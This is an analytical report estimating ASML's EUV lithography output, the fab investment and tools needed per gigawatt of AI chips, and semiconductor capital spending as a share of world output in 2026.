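Industry-wide sales give a slightly lower figure. ASML had revenue of €32.7 billion in 2025, of which €8.2 billion came from servicing and upgrading existing machines. The remaining €24.5 billion, or about $27 billion to $28 billion, equals 23 to 24 percent of the $116.9 billion that SEMI reported for wafer fab equipment. This share is approximate because ASML also sells some inspection machines, and Nikon and Canon sell older types of lithography tool. The industry average should be lower than the share at a leading-edge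 logic fab. For example, *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) puts the share for flash memory at only 10 to 12 percent.

Counting the tools gives a higher share. Twenty EUV tools at $240 million to $300 million each cost $4.8 billion to $6 billion. IBS's estimate of $20 billion for a 3 nm fab implies a tool budget of about $15 billion, so EUV would take 32 to 40 percent of it, before any DUV tools. But that fab estimate dates from 2023 and is probably too low, and newer EUV models are faster than Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour. A share of 25 to 30 percent for all lithography fits the evidence best.

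### How many tools ASML makes

Patel estimated in March 2026 that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV tools. ASML had been shipping them for roughly a decade, so it had delivered an average of 25 to 30 a year, with fewer in the early years and more in recent ones. In its July results, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard tools, more than twice that average. It planned to add 30 percent in 2027 and was investigating another 30 percent for 2028. On the earnings call, analysts and executives put the resulting capacity at about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

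| Year | Patel, March 2026 | ASML, July 2026 (standard tools only) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | about 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | – | about 110, under investigation |
| 2030 | 100, or slightly more | – |

The two forecasts are close for 2026 and 2027, but ASML could reach Patel's 2030 level in 2028. Patel had argued that ASML and its suppliers were not preparing for demand on the scale that AI companies expected, but four months later ASML was planning a faster increase than Patel had forecast. The 110 figure is only a possibility, though, and earlier forecasts of EUV output were too high. In the Goldman Sachs interview, Duval spoke of more than 80 EUV machines a year by 2025, a level that ASML now expects to reach in 2027.

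By July ASML had nearly all the orders it needed to fill its 2027 capacity, and many for 2028. Dassen said the company was not waiting for orders for all 110 tools before preparing to build them. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in October ASML told investors that even its planned increases would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028. According to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026), the company was looking for ways to go beyond a 30 percent increase in 2028, and some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030. Nordqvist notes that interest in ordering is not a sale and that customers can still revise their forecasts before delivery.

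If chipmakers retire no tools, ASML's plans would raise the number of EUV tools in use to between 315 and 365 at the end of 2026, between 400 and 450 at the end of 2027, and between 510 and 560 at the end of 2028. The number of tools would grow by 23 to 27 percent in 2027.

Printing capacity will grow faster than the number of tools because ASML is changing the models it sells. Its 2026 shipments include the older D model, while in 2027 it will ship mainly the E and F models, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese summary and transcript of the July call. Dassen estimated that ASML would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity in 2027 than it adds in 2026 while shipping only 30 percent more tools, which implies that the average new tool will be about 12 percent more productive. The world's total EUV capacity would then rise by 26 to 30 percent in 2027,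 or somewhat more, since many of the tools already in use are slower than those ASML sold in 2026.

Chipmakers can also increase output by upgrading the tools they already have. In an interview published by ASML (2026) with its July results, Dassen said that many upgrades are mainly software and take little machine time to install, so customers benefit immediately. Service and upgrade revenue was €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from €2 billion a year earlier, according to Gore-Langton and to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary* (2026). Part of the growth came from servicing more EUV machines.

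A new fab also needs DUV tools for the coarser layers. ASML expected to ship about 130 DUV immersion tools in 2026, roughly as many as in 2025. It announced the same percentage increases for them as for EUV tools, which would mean about 170 in 2027 and 220 in 2028.

### The supply chain behind each tool

Patel divides an EUV tool into four main parts. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source. The stage that holds and moves the mask comes from Connecticut, while the wafer stage and the optics come from Europe. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the most important optics.

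Zeiss's mirrors consist of many extremely thin layers, and a flaw in any layer or in the curvature can ruin the image. Patel recalls that each tool has about 18 mirrors, so making 65 tools a year takes about 1,200 mirrors and making 110 would take about 2,000. This is a small volume for a factory, and Patel calls the work artisanal. Perhaps fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss do it, and they are so specialized that the company cannot quickly hire and train many more.

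Dassen told analysts that the D model uses its own Zeiss optics and that ASML would use up nearly all of the remaining sets in 2026. After that, ASML could not build more D models even if customers wanted them.

ASML assembles and tests the complete tool in the Netherlands, then takes it apart, ships it to the customer on several aircraft, reassembles it and tests it again. According to Patel, this takes many months. Patel also says the supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies, counting those that supply ASML's suppliers, and a shortage of any essential part can delay the tool.

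ASML does not need new factory buildings for its planned expansion. Fouquet said on the July call that ASML could make 110 standard tools a year by using its existing cleanrooms more efficiently, which was why it could raise output at short notice. ASML also plans to keep enough flexibility to supply High-NA tools as demand develops. Zeiss has to expand at the same pace because every tool needs its mirrors. In March, Patel said that Zeiss had not tried to expand on a large scale and regarded growth from about 60 to 100 tools a year as a substantial increase.

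EUV tools cost little compared with the chip sales that depend on them. At the prices estimated above, all 65 standard tools that ASML will ship in 2026 cost about $16 billion to $20 billion in total, less than half of TSMC's third-quarter revenue. TSMC is only one of several buyers, and each will use the tools for many years. Patel estimates that about $1.2 billion of EUV tools can print the chips for a gigawatt of data center capacity, which costs around $50 billion.

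A lack of money was probably not limiting ASML's expansion in the second quarter of 2026. It spent €1.3 billion on research and development that quarter and still had free cash flow of €1.3 billion. It used €1.1 billion to buy back its own shares, even though demand exceeded its planned output, and ended the quarter with €7.6 billion in cash and short-term investments. A later section considers whether a much larger investment in ASML and Zeiss would bring more tools sooner.

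### High-NA tools and the larger mask

Intel was the first chipmaker to use High-NA tools for products on sale. ASML announced in July 2026 that Intel was using them to make some of its Core Ultra Series 3 processors. Customers had run more than 300,000 wafers on High-NA tools by October 2025, according to Dolphin Research, and the memory maker SK hynix had begun to receive its first. Sales are still small. ASML recognized revenue from one High-NA tool in the third quarter of 2025, two in the fourth and one in the second quarter of 2026.

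TSMC had held back on High-NA tools because of their price. On the July call, a UBS analyst cited TSMC's recent comments that the tools were too expensive, and asked whether customers might prefer to expose difficult layers three times on standard tools. Fouquet replied that every new generation of lithography had been designed to lower the cost of printing a pattern, but the saving came only once the new machines were as reliable as the old ones.

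Whether a High-NA tool lowers the machine cost of a layer depends on its speed and on how many standard exposures it replaces. A rough calculation can assume that a standard tool costs €240 million and a High-NA tool €350 million. If one High-NA exposure replaces two standard ones, the High-NA tool has the lower machine cost if it handles at least 73 percent as many wafers an hour. If it replaces three, 49 percent is enough. Savings on coating, etching and masks reduce the required speed further. But for a layer that a standard tool can print in one exposure, the High-NA tool would have to be 46 percent faster, so a fab has reason to use it only for the finest layers.

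High-NA optics make it harder to print wafers quickly. They shrink the mask pattern fourfold in one direction but eightfold in the other. With today's six-inch square masks, each exposure therefore covers a field of only 26 by 16.5 millimeters, half the usual size, and the tool has to print twice as many fields per wafer. The largest AI processors don't fit in a half-size field, so a fab has to print each one in two parts and join them exactly, which chipmakers call stitching.

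On September 8, 2026, ASML issued joint statements with TSMC, Samsung and Intel in support of larger masks (Chen, 2026, *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks*). *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck* (Leong, 2026) describes the announcements as a commitment by Samsung and TSMC to use High-NA in manufacturing. The new mask will measure 6 by 12 inches, according to *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* (Shilov, 2026). That is long enough to hold the pattern for a full-size field, so fabs will no longer need stitching for large processors.

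TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026) reports that ASML expects larger masks to make High-NA tools 40 percent more productive. Larger masks halve the number of fields, but they don't double the output because the tool still has to expose the same area of silicon. They mainly save the time the tool spends stopping and turning between fields.

Only TSMC gave a schedule. It plans to use High-NA in volume production from 2030, set up a pilot line for the larger masks by 2031 and have the new system fully ready by 2033, according to *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target* (Huang, 2026). TSMC will therefore start with six-inch masks and half-size fields. The change to larger masks takes years because the High-NA tools and the machines that make, inspect, clean and carry masks all have to handle the new format.

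Dent (2026), in *Samsung and TSMC hope AMSL's new machines will help*, presents the agreement as a response to the chip shortage, but on TSMC's schedule the agreement can do little to ease a shortage in 2027 or 2028. Most of the growth in EUV capacity until at least 2030 will have to come from standard tools.

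## How much fab investment a gigawatt of AI chips requires

Cloud companies and AI developers usually state their plans in gigawatts, the electric power the finished data centers will draw. Converting a gigawatt into fab investment means counting the wafers needed to make its chips, then the EUV exposures those wafers need, and finally the tools that can make that many exposures in a year.

### Wafers, exposures and tools

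In March 2026 Patel calculated that a gigawatt of systems using Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI processors, takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 wafers of 5 nm logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the type of memory chip in an HBM stack. The 3 nm figure probably covers more than the AI processors, because Nvidia is also moving most of its central processors, switches and network chips to 3 nm.

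At 20 EUV exposures each, the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million exposures. Patel estimates roughly 2 million for all the wafers, and layer counts from other sources give nearly the same total. ASML told investors in 2024 that DRAM would need about five EUV exposures per wafer in 2025 (van Gerven, *ASML Investor Day takeaways*, 2024). Figures in *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* (Live in the Future, 2026) imply about 14 for 5 nm logic.

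| Wafer type | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV exposures per wafer | Total exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.10 million |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | 14 | 0.08 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 5 | 0.85 million |
| Total | 231,000 | – | 2.03 million |

Memory accounts for more than 40 percent of the exposures, although a DRAM wafer needs only a quarter as many as a 3 nm wafer.

At Patel's 75 wafers an hour and 90 percent uptime, or about 590,000 exposures a year, the number of tools needed is:

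2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 = 3.4 tools

Patel rounds this up to 3.5 tools, worth $1.2 billion, or about $340 million each. At the $240 million to $300 million that ASML's results imply for a standard tool, they would cost $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. Each year, the tools make enough chips for one gigawatt.

### How fast the tools run in practice

Patel's 75 wafers an hour is about a third of the speed ASML advertises. The current model, the NXE:3800E, can process 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for its predecessor, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. At 230 an hour, 1.1 tools would be enough for a gigawatt of chips a year.

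The rated speed applies under favorable conditions. *EUV Industrialization*, a presentation by ASML staff (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), specifies 96 full fields per wafer and a dose, the light energy that reaches the wafer, of 30 millijoules per square centimeter. *ASML Dilemma* (Patel, Koch and Graphein, 2023) explains that the dose needed to print without errors rises exponentially as features shrink. Since the light source has limited power, the tool has to scan more slowly to deliver a higher dose. If scanning took up all of the tool's time, tripling the dose would cut 230 wafers an hour to 77, close to Patel's figure. The real loss would be smaller because the tool also spends time moving and aligning the wafer, which takes equally long at any dose.

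Tools also lose time to cleaning. According to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki, tin builds up on the mirror that collects the EUV light, and removing it takes a few days every couple of weeks. If that were still typical, 90 percent uptime would be too optimistic.

ASML's record of its customers' actual exposures points to even lower output. During 2022, cumulative exposures rose from 59 million to 111 million, while the total number of tools shipped rose from 127 to 181. That is about 340,000 exposures per tool, or 39 an hour around the clock. Chen (2023) made a similar calculation in *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* and considered several explanations, including high doses, idle tools and tools used for research. If the tools ran at 120 wafers an hour or more when they were working, they must have stood idle more than 60 percent of the time, though some had only just arrived.

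Maas and colleagues report that 51 tools each made more than 500,000 exposures in 2022, and that the best one averaged over 2,900 a day for a week. Patel's 590,000 a year is therefore realistic for a tool in a full fab, though the average tool fell far short of that in 2022.

A more recent estimate, in Chen (2026), *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, puts real throughput lower, at less than about 50 wafers an hour. In March 2026 SK hynix disclosed an order for EUV tools worth nearly 12 trillion won (about $8 billion), which Chen takes to mean about 40 machines. Chen assumes that half of them will support 100,000 additional DRAM wafers a month with five EUV layers each, so each tool would have to handle 833 wafers a day. But if SK hynix needs only ten of the tools for those wafers and wants the others for later expansion, the implied rate doubles.

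| Basis for the estimate | Exposures per tool per year | Tools for a gigawatt a year | Cost at $300 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated speed, 90% uptime | 1,810,000 | 1.1 | $0.3 billion |
| Best week of 2022, sustained all year | 1,060,000 | 1.9 | $0.6 billion |
| 75 wafers an hour, 90% uptime | 590,000 | 3.4 | $1.0 billion |
| ASML's planning rule | 540,000 | 3.7 | $1.1 billion |
| Average tool in 2022 | 340,000 | 5.9 | $1.8 billion |
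| SK hynix order, half the tools | 304,000 | 6.6 | $2.0 billion |

The planning rule is one tool per layer for about 45,000 wafer starts a month. Live in the Future dates it to 2018, when the tools were much slower, so 3.5 tools per gigawatt is more likely to be too high than too low for the machines ASML is shipping in 2026 and 2027. The SK hynix order is some evidence to the contrary. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the EUV tools cost only 4 percent of the roughly $50 billion needed to equip a gigawatt of data center.

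### Layers, yield and efficiency

The number of exposures per gigawatt also depends on the chips. Live in the Future lists about 25 EUV layers for TSMC's first 3 nm process, 19 for the cheaper version that followed and 20 to 22 for 2 nm. The count is rising faster in DRAM. Van Gerven reports that ASML expects seven to ten exposures by 2030, or fewer if memory makers adopt High-NA tools.

Yield matters because a fab has to process every wafer whether or not its chips work. Patel's wafer counts must already allow for some failures, so the table below shows only what happens if the yield of 3 nm chips falls from an assumed 80 percent to 60 percent.

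| Change from the base case | Exposures per gigawatt | Tools at 590,000 exposures a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 million | 3.4 |
| 25 EUV layers on 3 nm wafers | 2.31 million | 3.9 |
| 7 to 10 EUV layers on DRAM wafers | 2.4–2.9 million | 4.0–4.9 |
| 3 nm yield of 60% instead of 80% | 2.40 million | 4.1 |
| Chips draw 20% more power per wafer | 1.70 million | 2.9 |

Extra DRAM layers would matter more than any plausible change in the number of logic layers. But the table overstates their effect, because memory makers add layers to fit more data on each wafer, which reduces the number of wafers a gigawatt needs.

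The last row shows how measuring chips in gigawatts can make a fab look more productive. If a new processor uses more power for the same area of silicon, a gigawatt contains fewer processors and needs fewer wafers.

Better performance per watt lets each gigawatt do more computing without necessarily changing the number of wafers it requires. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, a second interview later in 2026, Patel says the chips that companies are installing in 2026 do three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation. If efficiency tripled, computing that previously took a gigawatt would take a third of a gigawatt, and the chips for it would require the yearly output of about 1.2 EUV tools instead of 3.5. Computing power therefore grows faster than the number of gigawatts, and fab investment per unit of computing falls much faster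 than fab investment per gigawatt.

### From EUV tools to a $6 billion fab

EUV tools are only part of a fab's equipment. In the second interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation to Dylan Patel), said he had used a language model to run SemiAnalysis's model of equipment spending and got $3 billion to $4 billion for all the tools needed to make a gigawatt of chips every year. He then assumed $6 billion to include cleanrooms and buildings.

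Dylan Patel did not dispute this estimate, but it rests on an AI's reading of a private model plus a round allowance for buildings, so it needs checking. One way to check it is to scale up from the cost of the EUV tools. Patel says EUV accounts for about 28 percent of the cost of a 3 nm wafer and a share in the teens for DRAM. In the base case, logic needs about 2.0 EUV tools and memory 1.4. At $240 million to $300 million per tool, dividing the cost of the tools by these shares, with 16 percent for DRAM, gives a total of $3.9 billion to $4.8 billion. This is only approximate, because the shares are of wafer cost, which includes materials and labor as well as tools.

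Lam Research, which makes etch and deposition tools, said on an October 2025 earnings call transcribed by AlphaStreet that every additional $100 billion of data center investment requires roughly $8 billion of wafer fab equipment. At that ratio, a gigawatt of data center capacity costing $50 billion requires about $4 billion of equipment. Lam has an interest in a high number because it sells this equipment, but its figure is close to the other estimates.

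If tools are 70 to 80 percent of a fab's cost, $3 billion to $4 billion of tools implies a total of about $4 billion to $6 billion. A separate estimate uses the cost per monthly wafer start. The capacity required is the yearly wafer count divided by 12, and the table shows the result of multiplying it by the costs for 3 nm logic, memory and packaging from the section on fab costs. Two entries are assumptions: 5 nm capacity costs $300,000 per monthly wafer start, and packaging requires as many wafers as 3 nm logic.

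| Capacity for a gigawatt a year | Wafers a month | Cost per monthly wafer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 4,600 | $400,000 | $1.8 billion |
| 5 nm logic | 500 | $300,000 | $0.2 billion |
| DRAM | 14,200 | $145,000–290,000 | $2.1–4.1 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | 4,600 | $90,000–275,000 | $0.4–1.3 billion |
| Total | – | – | about $4.4–7.4 billion |

Six billion dollars is near the middle of this range. Memory is the largest item, as it is in Live in the Future's cost breakdown for Nvidia's B200 processor, where memory makes up 45 percent of the production cost and logic 14 percent.

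The estimate is less certain for future American fabs. 2 nm fabs in the United States cost $0.8 million to $1.75 million per monthly wafer start. At those prices, the logic capacity alone would cost $3.7 billion to $8 billion, and the total would be $6 billion to $14 billion. Some of the higher cost would buy better chips, since a 2 nm wafer holds more transistors. Still, $6 billion could be too low by a factor of two for fabs that chipmakers build there in the next few years.

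### Why data centers cost so much more

The fab capacity to make a gigawatt of AI chips every year costs about 12 percent as much as equipping one gigawatt of data centers. Over five years, the same capacity supplies chips for five gigawatts, which cost $250 billion to equip, so the fab investment falls to 2.4 percent of the equipment cost.

Even that overstates the fab's share of the total. According to Patel, the usual figure of $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt covers only servers, networking and similar equipment. Buildings and power plants are extra, and companies have to start paying for them a year or more before the chips arrive.

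The gap widens when output grows, because the two kinds of spending follow different rules:

fab capex = $6 billion × increase in yearly output

data center capex = $50 billion × yearly output

Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. Going from 30 to 50 gigawatts a year requires fab capacity for another 20 gigawatts a year, at a one-time cost of about $120 billion. Equipping 50 gigawatts of data centers costs $2.5 trillion every year that output stays at that level.

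The $2.5 trillion may be too high. Patel estimates total AI capex at a little over $1 trillion for the 30 gigawatts of 2026, or about $35 billion per gigawatt. Even that includes some spending on buildings and power equipment for later years. At that rate, 50 gigawatts would cost $1.75 trillion, still nearly 15 times the fab capex.

The $120 billion includes $60 billion to $80 billion of tools, or 42 to 56 percent of the $143.9 billion that SEMI forecasts for all wafer fab equipment in 2026. That share seems high for AI but possible. Chipmakers can also meet some of the demand without new tools by making fewer chips for phones and PCs. In March, Patel expected smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026 as memory became scarcer and more expensive.

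The supply of EUV tools is a tighter constraint. Making 20 more gigawatts of chips a year would take 70 tools, at 3.5 per gigawatt. ASML expects to ship 65 standard tools in 2026 and about 85 in 2027. TSMC, which makes the logic but not the memory, would need 40 of the 70. The investment bank TD Cowen estimates that TSMC could get 38 of ASML's 88 EUV tools in 2027 but wants about 45, according to *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (Lapedus, 2026). TSMC also needs tools for phone chips, so growth of 20 gigawatts every year depends on faster tools, taking capacity from other products, or both.

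### The trillion-dollar claim

In the second interview, the host used the $6 billion figure to argue that fabs are an extraordinary investment. The argument assumes that a gigawatt of AI chips earns $100 billion a year. A fab that makes a gigawatt every year has one gigawatt in service in the first year, two in the second and five in the fifth:

1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 gigawatt-years

15 × $100 billion = $1.5 trillion

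The host rounded this down to more than $1 trillion of revenue from $6 billion of fab capex. The calculation assumes that each gigawatt is in service for all of its first year. If the chips arrive evenly through the year, the total is 12.5 gigawatt-years, or $1.25 trillion, which is still above $1 trillion.

The $100 billion is harder to defend. Patel said in the same interview that Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt, or $50 billion per gigawatt, and put the leading AI companies at $30 million to $40 million per megawatt. Those figures appear to count only inference, the computing that serves customers. Patel estimates that inference takes about 40 percent of the companies' computing, and research and training the rest. If so, $50 billion per gigawatt of inference is $20 billion per gigawatt overall, and 15 gigawatt-years would bring in $300 billion.

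The AI company has to pay for computing power out of its $300 billion in revenue. Renting it costs $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, including the data center, electricity and chips, so 15 gigawatt-years cost $150 billion to $225 billion. That leaves $75 billion to $150 billion before salaries and other expenses, which is a small fraction of the amount originally claimed but still 12 to 25 times the fab capex.

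Little of the revenue reaches the company that builds the fab. At $18,500 for a 3 nm wafer and $15,000 for a 5 nm wafer, TSMC would earn about $1.1 billion a year from the logic wafers for one gigawatt, or $5.5 billion over five years. Its logic capacity costs around $2 billion at the lower estimates, so the return is good but far below 100 to one. Dylan Patel raised the same objection when the host made the claim, saying that the revenue also has to cover operating costs, data centers, power, installation and the AI companies' research. The host replied that even if half of the revenue went to everyone else, more than $100 would remain for each dollar of fab capex.

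Splitting the revenue in half does not solve the problem, because every essential supplier has an equally good claim to it. Without mirrors from Zeiss, memory from SK hynix or turbines for the power plant, the gigawatt would earn nothing. If each supplier compared its own costs with the full $1.5 trillion, the same revenue would be counted many times. The value of one more fab is the extra revenue it makes possible minus the cost of everything else needed to earn that revenue.

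An additional gigawatt may bring in much less revenue than the average gigawatt, since prices can fall as supply grows. The host justified the $100 billion by assuming that AI becomes as capable as office workers and that a gigawatt could do the work of a million of them, each worth $100,000 a year. Fifty gigawatts would then add the equivalent of 50 million workers every year, and employers would probably not pay $100,000 for each. Dylan Patel pointed out that a million new software engineers would lower the price of software engineering. If doubling the supply of computing halved its price, total revenue would not rise.

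The price of computing has risen so far. Patel says that SpaceX has sold computing power for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt a year, two to three times the usual rate, and expects the leading AI companies to earn $70 million to $80 million per megawatt by the end of 2027. That forecast depends on whether they can release their best models. Current prices are good evidence that the next few gigawatts of chips are worth far more than the fabs that make them, but weak evidence of what the hundredth gigawatt will be worth.

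### The 200-gigawatt ceiling

In March, Patel used the figure of 3.5 tools per gigawatt to estimate the most AI chips that the world could make in 2030. The EUV tools already in use and the ones Patel expected ASML to ship through 2030 came to about 700:

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year. Patel considered this feasible because it would take only about a quarter of the total.

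The calculation assumes that every EUV tool works on AI chips, which Patel acknowledged was unrealistic. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers will still need some of them. It also includes the 100 tools that ASML would ship during 2030, many of which could not produce a full year's chips by December. Leaving out all 100 lowers the ceiling to about 170 gigawatts. The calculation also assumes that chipmakers retire no tools and have enough cleanrooms, memory and packaging capacity for all of them.

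Other assumptions make the ceiling too low. ASML has raised its plans since March, and if it ships 110 standard tools a year from 2028 to 2030, chipmakers will have 730 to 780, enough for 210 to 220 gigawatts. Patel also deliberately ignored improvements in tool speed. ASML (2025) told investors that customers were expecting to add about 30 percent more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024 with about the same number of new tools. The current model started at 195 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, and customers can upgrade it to 230. Live in the Future reports that a stronger light source could raise this to 330 around the end of the decade. If the average tool in 2030 makes a third more exposures than Patel assumed, 700 tools could supply about 270 gigawatts. More EUV layers in memory would offset some of this gain.

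ASML disputes that its tools will limit the AI expansion. On its first-quarter call in 2026, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said several times that ASML would not be the bottleneck, according to a forum summary on SemiWiki (2026). ASML has a commercial reason to reassure customers, but the numbers are compatible with Fouquet's view for the next few years. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, the 30 gigawatts that Patel expects in 2026 would take about 105 tools, roughly a third of those in use. The 90 to 100 gigawatts Patel expects in 2029 would take 315 to 350, about half of the tools chipmakers would have by then.

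## Fab investment as a share of world output

The chip industry will probably invest $240 billion to $290 billion in 2026, or about 0.2 percent of world output. A single 2 nm fab costs roughly a tenth as much, about what the world produces in two hours.

### The shares in 2026

Each share below is spending divided by 2026 gross world product, which the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts at $126.295 trillion. Using the newer but rounded figure of $128 trillion would make every share about 1 percent smaller.

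The equipment figures have changed more. In December 2026 SEMI raised its forecast for the year's sales of all chipmaking equipment from July's $165.9 billion to $182 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Investment Drives SEMI’s Semiconductor Equipment Sales Forecast to $279 Billion* (2026). Its forecast for wafer fab equipment (WFE) rose from $143.9 billion to $156.7 billion, with DRAM accounting for more than half of that increase. Even the new total may be a little low, since toolmakers billed $48.8 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $195 billion.

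These totals leave out buildings. If tools make up 75 percent of capex, as in a typical fab, $182 billion of equipment implies $243 billion of capex. *Semi CapEx to Hit $152 Billion in 2021* (Shilov, 2021) reports that chipmakers' capex was $113.1 billion in 2020, when fab tool sales were just over $71 billion. Capex was therefore 1.6 times equipment sales, a higher ratio than the 75 percent share implies. The same ratio in 2026 would give capex of $290 billion.

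The table's figure of $50 billion for leading-edge equipment spending is also an estimate. In June 2025, SEMI (2025) forecast that chipmakers would raise their spending on equipment for 7 nm and below from $26 billion in 2024 to over $50 billion in 2028. Steady growth would put 2026 at about $36 billion, which now looks too low. TSMC alone plans to spend $42 billion to $51 billion on advanced processes in 2026, and if three-quarters of that is for tools, TSMC would account for nearly all of the $36 billion. SEMI also expected capacity at 7 nm and below to grow by 178,000 wafers a month in 2026. At $300,000 of tools per monthly wafer start, three-quarters of the estimated cost of 3 nm capacity, this growth would cost $53 billion.

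| Spending | Amount | Source and year of the figure | Divided by $126,295 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 2 nm fab | $28 billion | IBS, 2023 | 0.022% |
| TSMC's 2026 capex | $62 billion (midpoint) | TSMC, 2026 | 0.049% |
| Leading-edge equipment | about $50 billion | Estimate based on SEMI, 2025 | 0.040% |
| All wafer fab equipment | $156.7 billion | SEMI, 2026, in EconoTimes | 0.124% |
| All chipmaking equipment | $182 billion | SEMI, 2026, in EconoTimes | 0.144% |
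| All chip-industry capex | $240–290 billion | Estimate for 2026 | 0.19–0.23% |
| Capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | $730 billion (midpoint) | Fitzgerald, 2026 | 0.58% |
| All AI capex | about $1 trillion | Patel, 2026 | 0.79% |

For TSMC, for example, the calculation is:

$62 billion ÷ $126,295 billion = 0.00049 = 0.049 percent

Many of the rows overlap, and the fab row covers several years of spending. If that spending is spread over three years, a $28 billion fab costs about 0.007 percent of world output a year.

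### Company budgets and industry totals

TSMC accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the industry's capital spending. It raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, from the $52 billion to $56 billion it expected in April, as CNA's *台積電調升今年資本支出到600億至640億美元* (2026) reports.

SEMI's regional forecasts allow a rough division of the rest, because most of the other large chipmakers concentrate their fabs in a few places. Samsung and SK hynix do most of their production in South Korea, and Intel has most of its newest fabs in the United States. SEMI's *Global Fab Equipment Investment Expected to Reach $110 Billion in 2025* (March 2025) forecasts 2026 equipment spending for each region. The table multiplies these forecasts by 1.33 to 1.6 to allow for buildings and other costs. Only the TSMC row is a company's own budget.

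| Spender | Equipment, 2026 forecast | Capex |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, worldwide | – | $62 billion |
| Fabs in South Korea (mainly Samsung and SK hynix) | $27 billion | $36–43 billion |
| Fabs in China (Chinese makers and some foreign ones) | $36 billion | $48–58 billion |
| Fabs in the Americas (Intel, Micron and others) | $20 billion | $27–32 billion |
| Japan, Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia | $22 billion | $29–35 billion |
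| Total | – | $202–230 billion |

The total is $40 billion to $60 billion below the estimate for the whole industry, largely because the regional forecasts are out of date. When SEMI made them, it expected fab equipment spending of $130 billion in 2026, about a fifth less than the spending on wafer fab equipment (WFE) it now expects. Raising every row except TSMC's in proportion adds about $30 billion to the total.

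Packaging and testing explain most of the remaining gap. SEMI's regional figures cover only wafer-processing equipment, but its December forecast also includes $17.7 billion of test equipment and $7.7 billion of assembly and packaging equipment. TSMC's budget includes its own packaging plants, while specialist packaging companies buy much of the rest. Some errors go the other way, such as counting TSMC's Arizona fabs in both its own budget and the figure for the Americas.

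Adding up company accounts would create other problems. Samsung makes phones, televisions and display panels as well as chips, so its total capex overstates its spending on chip factories. Micron's fiscal year ends around the start of September, so its 2026 figure includes spending from late 2025. Some companies subtract government grants or contributions from partners before reporting capex, and others don't.

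Payment, billing and production can also fall in different years within a single company. A chipmaker may pay a deposit long before delivery, whereas SEMI counts equipment when the toolmaker bills for it. Both can happen well before the equipment makes anything for sale. By SEMI's count, chipmakers spent $26 billion on advanced equipment in 2024, including $19 billion on equipment for 2 nm and below. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm the following year.

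SEMI's own series also differ in scope. One covers only fabs that use 300-millimeter wafers, and in 2026 SEMI expected equipment spending at these fabs to pass $150 billion for the first time in 2027. The July WFE forecast, which also includes tools for smaller wafers and mask-making equipment, implies about $175 billion for that year. The two measures are close for memory. In June, SEMI (2026) put 300-millimeter memory equipment at $52 billion for 2026, and the July WFE forecast for DRAM and flash memory together was $52.7 billion.

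### The share since 2000

Equipment sales are the best guide to the long-run trend because SEMI has counted them in much the same way for decades. The table compares them with world output and with chip sales, for which the Semiconductor Industry Association publishes annual totals. World output figures from 2008 onward come from the IMF, and those for 2000 are rounded.

| Year | World output | Equipment sales | Share of output | Chip sales | Relative to output |
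|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about $34 trillion | $48 billion | 0.14% | $204 billion | 0.60% |
| 2008–2017, average | $73.8 trillion | $37 billion | 0.05% | $309 billion | 0.42% |
| 2020 | $86.2 trillion | $71 billion | 0.08% | $440 billion | 0.51% |
| 2021 | $98.4 trillion | $103 billion | 0.10% | $556 billion | 0.56% |
| 2025 | $118.2 trillion | $135 billion | 0.11% | $792 billion | 0.67% |
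| 2026, forecast | $126.3 trillion | $182 billion | 0.14% | – | – |

Chipmakers' spending on equipment has risen and fallen repeatedly as a share of world output since 2000. In 2026 the share will be almost exactly what it was in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom. Equipment sales fell by about 40 percent in 2001, and in 2009, during the financial crisis, they were only about $16 billion, or less than 0.03 percent of world output. Growth in the share therefore depends on the starting year, with a fivefold rise since 2009 but almost none since 2000.

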